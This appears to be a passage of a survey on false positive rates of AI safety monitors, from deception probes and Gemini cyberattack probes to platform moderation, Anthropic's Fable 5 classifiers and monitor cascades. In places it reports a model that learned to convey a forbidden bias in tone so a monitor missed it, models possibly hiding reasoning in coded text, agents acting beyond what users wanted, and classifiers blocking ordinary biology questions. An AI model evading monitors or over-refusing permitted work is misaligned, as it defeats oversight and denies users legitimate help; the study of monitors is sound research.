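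Probes that combine information from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points of recall under the same mistakes. When every second word contained a typo, two designs that give more weight to the most informative tokens lost about 4 points, while one that averages all tokens equally lost 17. For the single-token probe, adding a fixed 30-token suffix and applying the probe after it cut the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Training on misspelled messages cut the loss to 3.7.

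An unfamiliar kind of text affected false positives much more than typos did. David and colleagues trained five types of probe on 28 of their 29 datasets and tested each on the remaining one, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. When the remaining dataset was APIGen-MT, which contains harmless multi-turn conversations involving software tools, each type flagged more than 97 percent of it.

The probes may also have flagged the left-out conversations for resembling attacks in the remaining training data. That data included 5,000 harmless examples of tool use, but also about 6,000 examples from two collections of agent tasks, nearly all of them attacks. David and colleagues argue more generally that their probes learned a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets. The left-out conversations differed from the training data in topic, length and format at once, so the test can't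 isolate the effect of any one difference.

### Probes for deception

Some probes are designed to detect deception by the model rather than harmful requests from users. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of these probes, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on statements of fact that the model completed when told to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which characters had a reason to lie.

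Gupta and colleagues built tests in which the model says something false, or repeats someone else's lie, without misleading the user. In the recital test, for example, the user supplies a line about a grandmother's surgery, and the model speaks it while playing a student in a rehearsal. Every flag in these tests counts as a false positive.

| Test | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 87–100% |
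| "Wrong answers only" game | 87–100% |
| Counterfactual statements | 87–100% |
| Reciting a supplied line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for the facts probe, 96% for the role-play probe |
| Speaking as a visiting alien | Below 36% |
| Paraphrasing a lie | Below 36% |
| Translating a lie into Spanish | Below 36% |

The ranges cover both probes, and the role-play probe had the higher rate throughout. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes respond to role-play, falsehood or the topic of deception, not to an intention to deceive. They don't extend this conclusion to other probes.

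Neither falsehood nor role-play explains every row. A peasant who believes that human eyes can see evil spirits says something false, yet the facts probe rarely flagged the peasant. The alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the alien's lower rate may partly reflect true answers.

The low rates for paraphrase and translation are also hard to interpret. In the published examples, the model surrounds the lie with ordinary remarks, such as announcing a paraphrase. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the whole response, so those remarks could have diluted a high score on the lie itself. We would also need to know whether the probes catch real deception in Spanish. If they don't, their low false positive rate there isn't reassuring, just as a low rate on Hindi isn't reassuring for a guard model that can't process Hindi.

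These tests change what the model is doing as well as its style, so they don't hold content fixed. For example, a sarcastic answer to a factual question has a different literal meaning from a sincere one. The tests are best read as evidence that a probe can respond to a manner of speaking instead of what it was meant to detect.

### Knowing that a flagged case is harmless

It is much harder to show that a model's false statement isn't deceptive than to show that a question about baking bread is harmless, because deception depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, and that role-play is one of the main reasons.

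In one scenario from the MASK dataset, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, so the response looks more like fiction than a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have made the model more suspicious.

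The role-play probe's training data label a model as deceptive when it plays a character who lies. In the recital test, Gupta and colleagues label a model as honest when it recites a character's lie at the user's request. Both labels are defensible, but the two situations differ only slightly, so the probe's false positives partly reflect how its training data define deception.

A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon that identity. They argue that its claim to be Qwen might then be an honest mistake. Whether a monitor is right to flag the claim depends on whether Gemini believes it, which researchers can only infer from how the model behaves elsewhere.

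A few wrong labels, like a few mistranslated prompts, can inflate a low false positive rate. A rate near 90 percent, like those for sarcasm, is much harder to explain by labeling errors.

### Probes built for Gemini

The Gemini study is closer to real use than the tests above, and its findings informed probes that Google has deployed. The study's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them only on short prompts and tested them on text from different sources, including multi-turn conversations and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They compared the probes with language models prompted to detect attacks.

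The first four columns of figures are false positive rates, and the last is the share of attacks that each monitor missed in very long prompts.

| Monitor | Coding prompts | Security questions | Very long prompts | Multi-turn security conversations | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
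| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 14.8% | 55.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show that a probe's design can determine which error an unfamiliar format causes. Averaging dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so the linear probe passed nearly everything. Taking the highest scores has the opposite problem, because a longer prompt gives more chances for a harmless token to score high. If each harmless token independently had a probability q of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of n tokens would set off a false alarm with probability

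1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is one in a million, that probability is 0.1 percent for 1,000 tokens but 59 percent for 900,000. The chosen probe limits both problems by taking weighted averages within ten-token windows and using the highest average.

The chosen probe's false positive rate was no higher than those of the three language models on security questions and multi-turn conversations, but it was higher than Flash's and Pro's on coding prompts and very long prompts. The probes had trained on examples of security questions and multi-turn conversations, which may explain their advantage there. The multi-turn rates are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, in which case the gap between the chosen probe and Flash would be five conversations.

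The study's overall error measure gives the most weight to false positives on ordinary prompts. The chosen probe's error was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 for Flash, 2.21 for Pro and 3.71 for Flash Lite, with wide margins of uncertainty. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as these language models, which makes it attractive as a first check before a more expensive monitor.

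Few of these tests concern style in the sense of dialect, terseness or second-language English. Varying the length or number of turns changes the format, and moving from general chat to coding prompts mostly changes the topic. The closest test of style used attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives. The chosen probe missed 42.5 percent of these, compared with 8.6 percent of short attacks in their usual form. Flash missed 20.7 percent of the narratives and 8.6 percent of the short attacks. No harmless requests were rewritten as narratives, so we can't tell whether that style also affects the false positive rate.

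### Monitors of written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read those steps for signs of harmful plans. Any unusual style in these steps would be the model's own, such as private shorthand, mixed languages or text that people find hard to follow.

The false positive rates above come from probes and from language models that judge users' requests, so they don't apply to monitors of reasoning. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's agent guards could read the agent's notes, but the experiment reworded only the user's request. Strange but harmless reasoning will probably raise false alarms if a monitor treats text it can't interpret as suspicious. If the monitor flags only explicit statements of bad intent, false alarms may fall while it misses more harm.

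Measuring this would require examples of harmless reasoning in an unusual style, which are again hard to label. Smith and colleagues consider the label generally unambiguous when a model states plainly that it intends to deceive. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence for a harmless label, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. If the reasoning is also hard to read, a person can't easily confirm that it is harmless.

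To test whether a monitor wrongly flags unusual writing, researchers could take readable reasoning that people have judged harmless and compress it or translate parts of it. The reasoning would still be harmless, so any new flags would be false positives. But artificial shorthand may not resemble what models produce by themselves. Researchers could also collect strange reasoning that models produce unprompted in tasks such as arithmetic exercises, where a harmful plan is unlikely. However, a monitor that doesn't flag strange reasoning about arithmetic might still flag strange reasoning about someone's email.

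The harm may also be in the style. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model wrote more critical summaries of applicants from the disfavoured groups, which conveyed the bias without mentioning nationality. A monitor that ignored tone would miss this bias.

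Developers would also have to decide what a flag means. Smith and colleagues warn that future models might hide their reasoning in coded text or stop reasoning in natural language. A company worried about this could reasonably send all unreadable reasoning for human review, even if most of it is harmless. Those flags would be correct if the rule is that reasoning must be readable, but they would be false positives if the company treated them as evidence of a harmful plan.

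## Observations of deployed systems

People write to a deployed system however they normally write, so its records contain the slang, hurried writing and mixed dialects that most test sets lack. Companies keep nearly all of those records private. Outsiders mostly have to rely on removals, appeals, interviews and complaints, which don't show how many harmless messages the monitor scored, so they can't calculate a false positive rate.

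### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

The most detailed outside review of how a platform treats a dialect concerns Palestinian Arabic. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech. Meta's Oversight Board called for an independent review, and Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to conduct it.

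BSR (2022) concluded in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. BSR saw internal data but judged it not good enough to publish in detail, so the review contains no error rates.

A count per user adjusts for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for how much they posted, so it is not a false positive rate. If a classifier flags 1 percent of harmless posts in both languages, 1,000 people who each write 20 harmless posts will get 200 false positives, and 1,000 people who each write 10 will get 100. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules.

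The review describes several possible causes of the gap, and only one of them is classifier error on a dialect.

| Cause | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Meta banned praise of designated organisations, with no exception for Hamas as the government of Gaza | Clear, but removals that follow the rule are not classifier errors |
| Coverage | Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic and none for Hebrew | Clear |
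| Classifier error | Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic | Inferred, not measured |
| Routing | Posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect | Possible, not measured |
| Staffing | Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers when cases rose as much as tenfold | Staff accounts and internal data |
| Blocklist | A contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque, because an armed group's name contains it | One documented error |

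The difference in coverage alone could have produced a gap. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta had no classifier to wrongly flag harmless Hebrew, however unusual the writing, or to catch harmful Hebrew. BSR did find that Meta missed more harmful content in Hebrew.

BSR gives two reasons to suspect the classifiers. Palestinian Arabic is less common than other dialects, and the training labels came from human reviewers, some of whom probably misread it. These are the scarcity and mislabelling explanations again, and BSR tested neither. If mislabelling is a cause, routing errors could also contribute to classifier errors, because a misrouted post can be given the wrong training label.

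In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to the moderators most likely to understand it. An internal assessment had concluded that dialect-based routing would make moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise, which suggests that misrouting had caused some errors. Meta says it expects fewer mistakes, but the update contains no error rates from before or after the change.

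### Interviews about four languages

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, spent 18 months studying the moderation of content in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of North Africa), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Its researchers interviewed social media users, digital rights advocates, language activists and technology company representatives, among others, for *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). CDT calls all four languages "low resource" because they have little data for training accurate models.

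In *New CDT research report*, CDT's research director, Thakur, summarises the findings of Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024). Thakur attributes inaccurate automated moderation to inadequate training data and a lack of diversity in the teams that build language software.

Two other findings show why it is hard to blame a particular removal on a classifier. Users told CDT that they resort to mass reporting because the normal reporting tools don't work, so a post may disappear because many people reported it. Users who suspect political censorship also write in "algospeak", disguising words to get past moderation algorithms. This makes a harmless post look more like posts that evade the rules, so it could cause the false positive the user was trying to avoid.

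Interviews are good at uncovering these problems but can't measure how common they are. Someone who remembers an unjust removal may have broken a rule without knowing it, and people whose posts stayed up have little to report. The four cases also differ in how much they reveal about style. The Maghrebi Arabic case directly concerns dialect, while a classifier that fails on Quechua may simply be unable to interpret the language.

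### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared these reports for the eight largest social media platforms.

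Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Even a report covering all 24 would leave out Arabic and Turkish, and the law doesn't require figures by dialect.

The platforms also report accuracy, precision and recall, but not false positive rates. If a platform calculated all three on the same posts, we can work out the share of those posts that were harmful, h, and the false positive rate. With accuracy A, precision P and recall R,

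h = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

false positive rate = h × R(1 − P)/P / (1 − h)

Applying this to the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected gives strange results:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less | 0.03% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less | 0.05% or less |
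| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 62% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% | 0.0003% |

TikTok surely doesn't flag 62 percent of harmless posts. A set of posts that is 96 percent harmful can't be a random sample of uploads, so TikTok must have measured something else or used different posts for different figures. The 62 percent is also very sensitive to rounding. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88 percent, which is higher than the accuracy it reports. YouTube probably defines recall differently from the other platforms, because its figure is so low.

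The law allows much of this confusion. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that it doesn't define what "accuracy" should be calculated from. One platform can have staff re-examine a sample of its removals, while another can count every removal that nobody successfully appealed as correct. Under the second method, a platform could raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

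Differences in precision between languages can mislead even when one platform measures them properly. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a recall of 50 percent in two languages. If 2 percent of posts are harmful in the first language and 0.5 percent in the second, its precision is 91 percent in the first and 72 percent in the second, although it flags harmless posts at the same rate in both.

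Outsiders can't always tell which removals were automated. Platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it had made them almost instantly.

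### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals are the best public evidence of how many mistakes platforms make. According to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years under the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million.

People who appeal differ from those who don't, so the 30 percent can't be applied to everyone else. But Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show that reversals still set a minimum:

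wrongful removals ≥ (1 − e) × reversals

Here e is the share of reversals made for reasons other than error, such as new evidence from the user. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong when e is zero, and at least 4.2 percent when e is 10 percent. These minimums hold no matter who appeals. "Wrong" means contrary to the platform's own policy, so the method can't detect an unfair policy. The result is a share of removals, not of harmless posts.

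Appeals can establish a minimum error rate for each dialect, but never a maximum. Proving that a platform makes more mistakes on one dialect requires a minimum for that dialect and a maximum for the others, so appeals alone can't prove it. Agarwal and colleagues say their method can't evaluate discrimination.

Counts of successful appeals can even rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in the standard variety of a language and 3,000 in a dialect. Users appeal 30 percent of the removals in the standard variety, and reviewers reverse 80 percent of those they review. Users appeal 10 percent of the removals in the dialect, and reviewers who don't know the dialect reverse only 40 percent of those. The platform then records 240 reversals in the standard variety and 120 in the dialect, so the dialect appears to have half as many wrongful removals when it has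 three times as many.

Outside appeal bodies could reduce the problem of reviewers who share the platform's blind spots. The DSA provides for such bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues report that in the first half of 2025, outside appeal bodies overturned 52 percent of the platform decisions in the cases they closed. But they reviewed only a little over 1,800 disputes, all brought by people persistent enough to take their case outside the platform.

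### University decisions on AI-text detectors

Universities have responded to false positives by switching detectors off. Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that even Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1 percent would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Vanderbilt also cited evidence that detectors flag non-native English speakers more often.

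Vanderbilt based that decision on the company's claim and on published tests rather than on errors counted among its own students. Australian Catholic University had more experience of its own when it dropped the same tool in March 2025. It told ABC News that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all its misconduct referrals in 2024, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector's output was the only evidence.

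Dismissals are a poor measure of false positives because students who used AI may be cleared for lack of proof, and innocent students may confess or accept a penalty to end the matter. The overall dismissal rate also includes accusations that didn't involve a detector, and doesn't show whether second-language students were accused more often.

Universities are nevertheless better placed than platforms to measure the problem. Many still have student papers from before ChatGPT, along with records of the students' language backgrounds. A university could run a detector on those papers to find the false positive rate for each language group among its own students, as was done for one master's programme with the admissions essays described earlier.

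### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that check for requests it considers dangerous, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Users soon complained that harmless chats had set off the classifiers. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Anthropic as saying that the classifiers trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

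This isn't a false positive rate either, because it includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a flag, a flag in 5 percent of sessions would mean flags on about 0.26 percent of requests. The volume of complaints is weak evidence of the rate. The Register cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users, so wrongly blocking one user in a thousand would affect at least 18,000 people.

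Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, with a much larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

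The biology classifier was broader still. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but does not report recall for either version.

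*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test from before the August update, shows what these blocks depended on. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, each with the same short instruction.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
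| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* presents the higher rate of blocked questions in high-school biology than in virology as a key finding, but each subject had only 15 questions, so the difference could be chance. The difference between biology and mathematics could not be chance. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. All the questions were in the ordinary English of exams, so the classifier was reacting to their topic, as in the bath bomb example. Most published complaints about Fable 5 also involve reactions to topic, so they are weak evidence about style.

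A complaint may not identify the cause of a block even if it quotes the blocked message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and web results, so a user who types only "hello" could be blocked because of other text. If the user switches back to Fable, an earlier request still in the conversation can set off the classifier again, so one error may look like several.

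Users didn't complain about other errors because they couldn't see them. At launch, Anthropic downgraded some requests about developing AI models without telling users. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make these downgrades visible and give developers using its API a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic uses a classifier to block requests for the model's private reasoning. The company's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that they can trigger it by asking for a "scratchpad" section or a field named "reasoning" in the output, and advises them to ask for a short explanation instead. This is the closest example of an effect of style in Anthropic's documents, because a developer who only wanted a clear answer could get a different verdict by changing a label. But a full record of the reasoning and a short explanation are also different requests, so the effect isn't purely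 one of wording.

### Charging for blocked requests

By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. It charged for requests blocked in the biology, AI-development and reasoning-extraction categories, but not in the cybersecurity or general-harms categories. The company said it did this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

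Anthropic explains on its help page that it chose the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but in its developer documentation it justifies the choice by saying that it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. A category can have a low volume of false positives and still have a high rate. If users send a million harmless requests, 10,000 of them about biology, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of the biology requests, the false positives are only 0.1 percent of all harmless requests but 10 percent of the harmless biology requests. Anthropic doesn't publish its false positive figures or the denominator it uses to calculate the rates.

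The false positive rate also depends on what the company counts as a mistake. Anthropic still intends to block a large share of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends, such as those about toxicology or drug design. If it counts those blocks as correct, the rate can be low even when many honest researchers can't use the model for their work.

None of these accounts breaks errors down by language, dialect or style. If the biology classifier did flag second-language English more often, the additional mistakes would disadvantage those writers, as would getting an answer from another model.

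### What a company would have to release

To calculate false positive rates, a company would have to draw a random sample from all the messages its monitor scored, including those it passed. People who know the relevant dialects would then label each message harmful or harmless without seeing the monitor's verdicts. For each group of writers, the company could publish how many harmless messages the monitor flagged and how many it passed, and the same two counts for harmful messages. It would also need to state the dates, the classifier version and threshold, and how it decided which group a message belonged to. Publishing the scores would let outsiders check whether a gap between groups disappears at another threshold.

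A platform with human moderators would need to record the classifier's verdict separately from the reviewer's decision, along with the rule the reviewer applied and whether the reviewer knew the dialect. In the Palestinian case, a high false positive rate in the classifier's verdicts would suggest that the classifier was the problem. If those verdicts were mostly right but reviewers who didn't know the dialect removed harmless posts, the problem would be how posts were routed to reviewers.

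Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar standard for appeals. A platform would set the policy area, language, market and period in advance, then publish how many removals it made, how many users could appeal and how many it reversed. It would also commit beforehand to a maximum error rate, which the DSA doesn't require. Adding dialect to the categories would at least show where few people appeal.

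Even complete counts would not separate the effect of style from that of topic. Without publishing anyone's messages, a company could test for the effect of style by rewriting harmless messages in different styles, keeping the content the same, and running them through its deployed classifier.

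## What uneven false positive rates do in a monitoring pipeline

Companies rarely publish false positive rates for different groups of writers, so this section uses invented numbers to illustrate the effects of a gap between groups. A service receives 10 million messages a day, and 2 percent of them are in a style that was rare in its monitor's training data. In both styles, 1 message in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor's recall is 90 percent. The false positive rate is 0.1 percent for the common style and 1 percent for the rare one.

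In one of the tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged about ten times as many safe emails in translation as in English. Tests that reworded English requests to agents mostly found much smaller gaps in false positive rates, or none.

### One monitor

| | Common style | Rare style | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 9,800,000 | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful messages | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
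| Harmful messages flagged | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| False alarms | about 9,800 | about 2,000 | about 11,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.12% |
| Precision | 8% | 0.9% | 7% |

Precision is low even in the common style because harm is so rare. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × recall / false positive rate

The odds of harm before a flag are 1 to 9,999. A flag raises them to about 1 to 11 in the common style (a factor of 900), but only to about 1 to 111 in the rare style (a factor of 90). Flags would be equally reliable in both styles only if harm were about ten times as common in the rare one.

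The overall false positive rate barely reflects the gap between writing styles. The rare style makes up 2 percent of the traffic and 17 percent of the false alarms, but closing the gap completely would lower the overall rate only from 0.12 to 0.10 percent. A company that tracks only the overall rate would have little reason to look for the problem.

### Two monitors with a shared weakness

Many services send flagged messages to a second, more expensive monitor, an arrangement called a cascade. Suppose that the second monitor also flags 10 percent of the first monitor's false alarms in the common style but 50 percent of those in the rare style, because it has the same weakness as the first. For simplicity, suppose also that it never clears a harmful message.

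| After both monitors | Common style | Rare style |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms sent to reviewers | about 980 | about 1,000 |
| Harmful messages sent to reviewers | 882 | 18 |
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 47% | 1.8% |

The cascade removes 83 percent of all false alarms, but it widens the gap in false positive rates between the styles from tenfold to fiftyfold. Half of the remaining false alarms come from 2 percent of the traffic.

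A cascade works well when its monitors make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the chance that two safeguards both miss an attack. The same formula gives the chance that two monitors both flag a harmless message:

P(both flag) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the second monitor would have the same false positive rates as the first if it read all the traffic. With independent errors, only about 10 false alarms in the common style and 20 in the rare style would get past both. The 980 and 1,000 in the example correspond to correlations of about 0.1 and 0.5. Even a weak correlation has a large effect when false positives are rare, because f₁f₂ is then tiny.

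Shared errors also make it risky to treat agreement between monitors as evidence that a flag is right. In the example, the second monitor agrees with 50 percent of the flags in the rare style and 17 percent of those in the common style. Judged by agreement, flags in the rare style look about three times as reliable as those in the common style, but they are about a ninth as reliable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating errors from agreement usually assume independent mistakes and fail when models share them.

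### Do real monitors share false positives?

Some monitors wrongly flag the same harmless inputs, but the amount of overlap varies widely. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around an open model, including a guard model, two probes and a filter based on word probabilities. Based on each safeguard's separate results, 60 percent of the harmless test prompts would have been blocked by at least one safeguard. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81 percent, so the safeguards tended to block the same prompts.

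Overlap between the safeguards' false positives reduces the number of users wrongly blocked when any one safeguard can block a message, but increases it in a cascade, where a message must fail every check to be blocked. When tested together, the safeguards blocked 83 percent of the harmless prompts. Separate tests can't fully predict the combined result because some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one checks it.

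*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positives on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks on AI systems. As the number of such words rose from one to three, the false positive rate rose from 1.8 to 10.6 percent for the guard model Granite, from 0 to 3.5 percent for Qwen3Guard and from 0 to 2.7 percent for Llama Guard 4. Two other guards flagged none of the prompts. This suggests that guards from different companies can have the same weakness. However, the rates don't show whether the guards flagged the same prompts, and the increases amount to just four prompts for Qwen3Guard and three for Llama Guard 4. The weakness also has more to do with particular words than with style.

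The translation results are a weaker hint. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, some guards from different developers, including Nemotron 3.5 30B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.5 9B, blocked more safe actions when requests were in Amharic, but others, such as Nemotron Nano 9B, blocked fewer.

The best counterexample comes from computer security. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five language models look for signs of intrusion in computer records. In one set of results, the models produced 37 distinct false positives. Two models shared one of these, and each of the others came from a single model. False positives also overlapped little when models received the same events in two different data formats. A second monitor may therefore correct more errors if it reads the evidence in another form, but whether the monitors' errors are independent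 or overlap should be measured on the text in question rather than assumed.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented production cascade developed from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are monitors trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for blocking help with weapons that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. A later version, for chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations and 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In that version, one classifier checked requests, another checked answers, and either could block a conversation, so the system was not yet a cascade.

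Even this version, which had a low overall false positive rate, had a rate of 1.50 percent on MMLU's chemistry exam questions and 26.05 percent on those from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. That gap comes from topic and difficulty rather than style, but a low overall rate could also hide a gap between writing styles.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four systems. An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the request that led to it.

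| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious failures per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The paper presents the final system's 0.05 percent refusal rate as a large improvement on the 0.38 percent from 2025. However, the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Small differences between these rates mean little, because the rates include correct refusals and come from different periods. The final system's clearest gain is its lower cost.

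In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier, and 0.05 percent of all traffic is refused. With 10 million messages a day, that would be 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The classifier evidently prevents most of the probe's false alarms from becoming refusals. But the overall refusal rate would still be about 0.05 percent if the rate were 0.5 percent for a group that sends 2 percent of the messages and 0.04 percent for everyone else.

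The classifier is also only a partly independent check, because the final score still includes the probe's score, weighted at 0.55 to the classifier's 0.45. Suppose the probe scores a harmless message +2, the classifier scores it −2, and the system refuses anything above 0. The combined score is +0.2, so the system refuses the message even though the classifier's score was as far below the threshold as the probe's was above it. Anthropic doesn't publish the real threshold.

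Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it doesn't show how often a probe and a classifier would both flag harmless text in a rare style. They also trained that probe on another Constitutional Classifier's scores, which could pass any bias against a style on to the probe. They report that training on ordinary labels worked about as well, but they don't report whether it changed which harmless messages the probe flagged.

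Cascades can also differ in which messages they recheck. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade in which a language model rechecks only the roughly 8 percent of requests with uncertain probe scores, so it can't correct the error when the probe scores a harmless message as clearly harmful.

### Claude Code's two-stage check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false positive rates for each stage of another cascade. A classifier decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may take an action without asking the user. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the same model reconsiders with written reasoning.

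| Stage | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage keeps only about one false alarm in 20, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. Both stages receive the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second stage's careful reasoning can correct a hasty reading but can't supply information that the text lacks.

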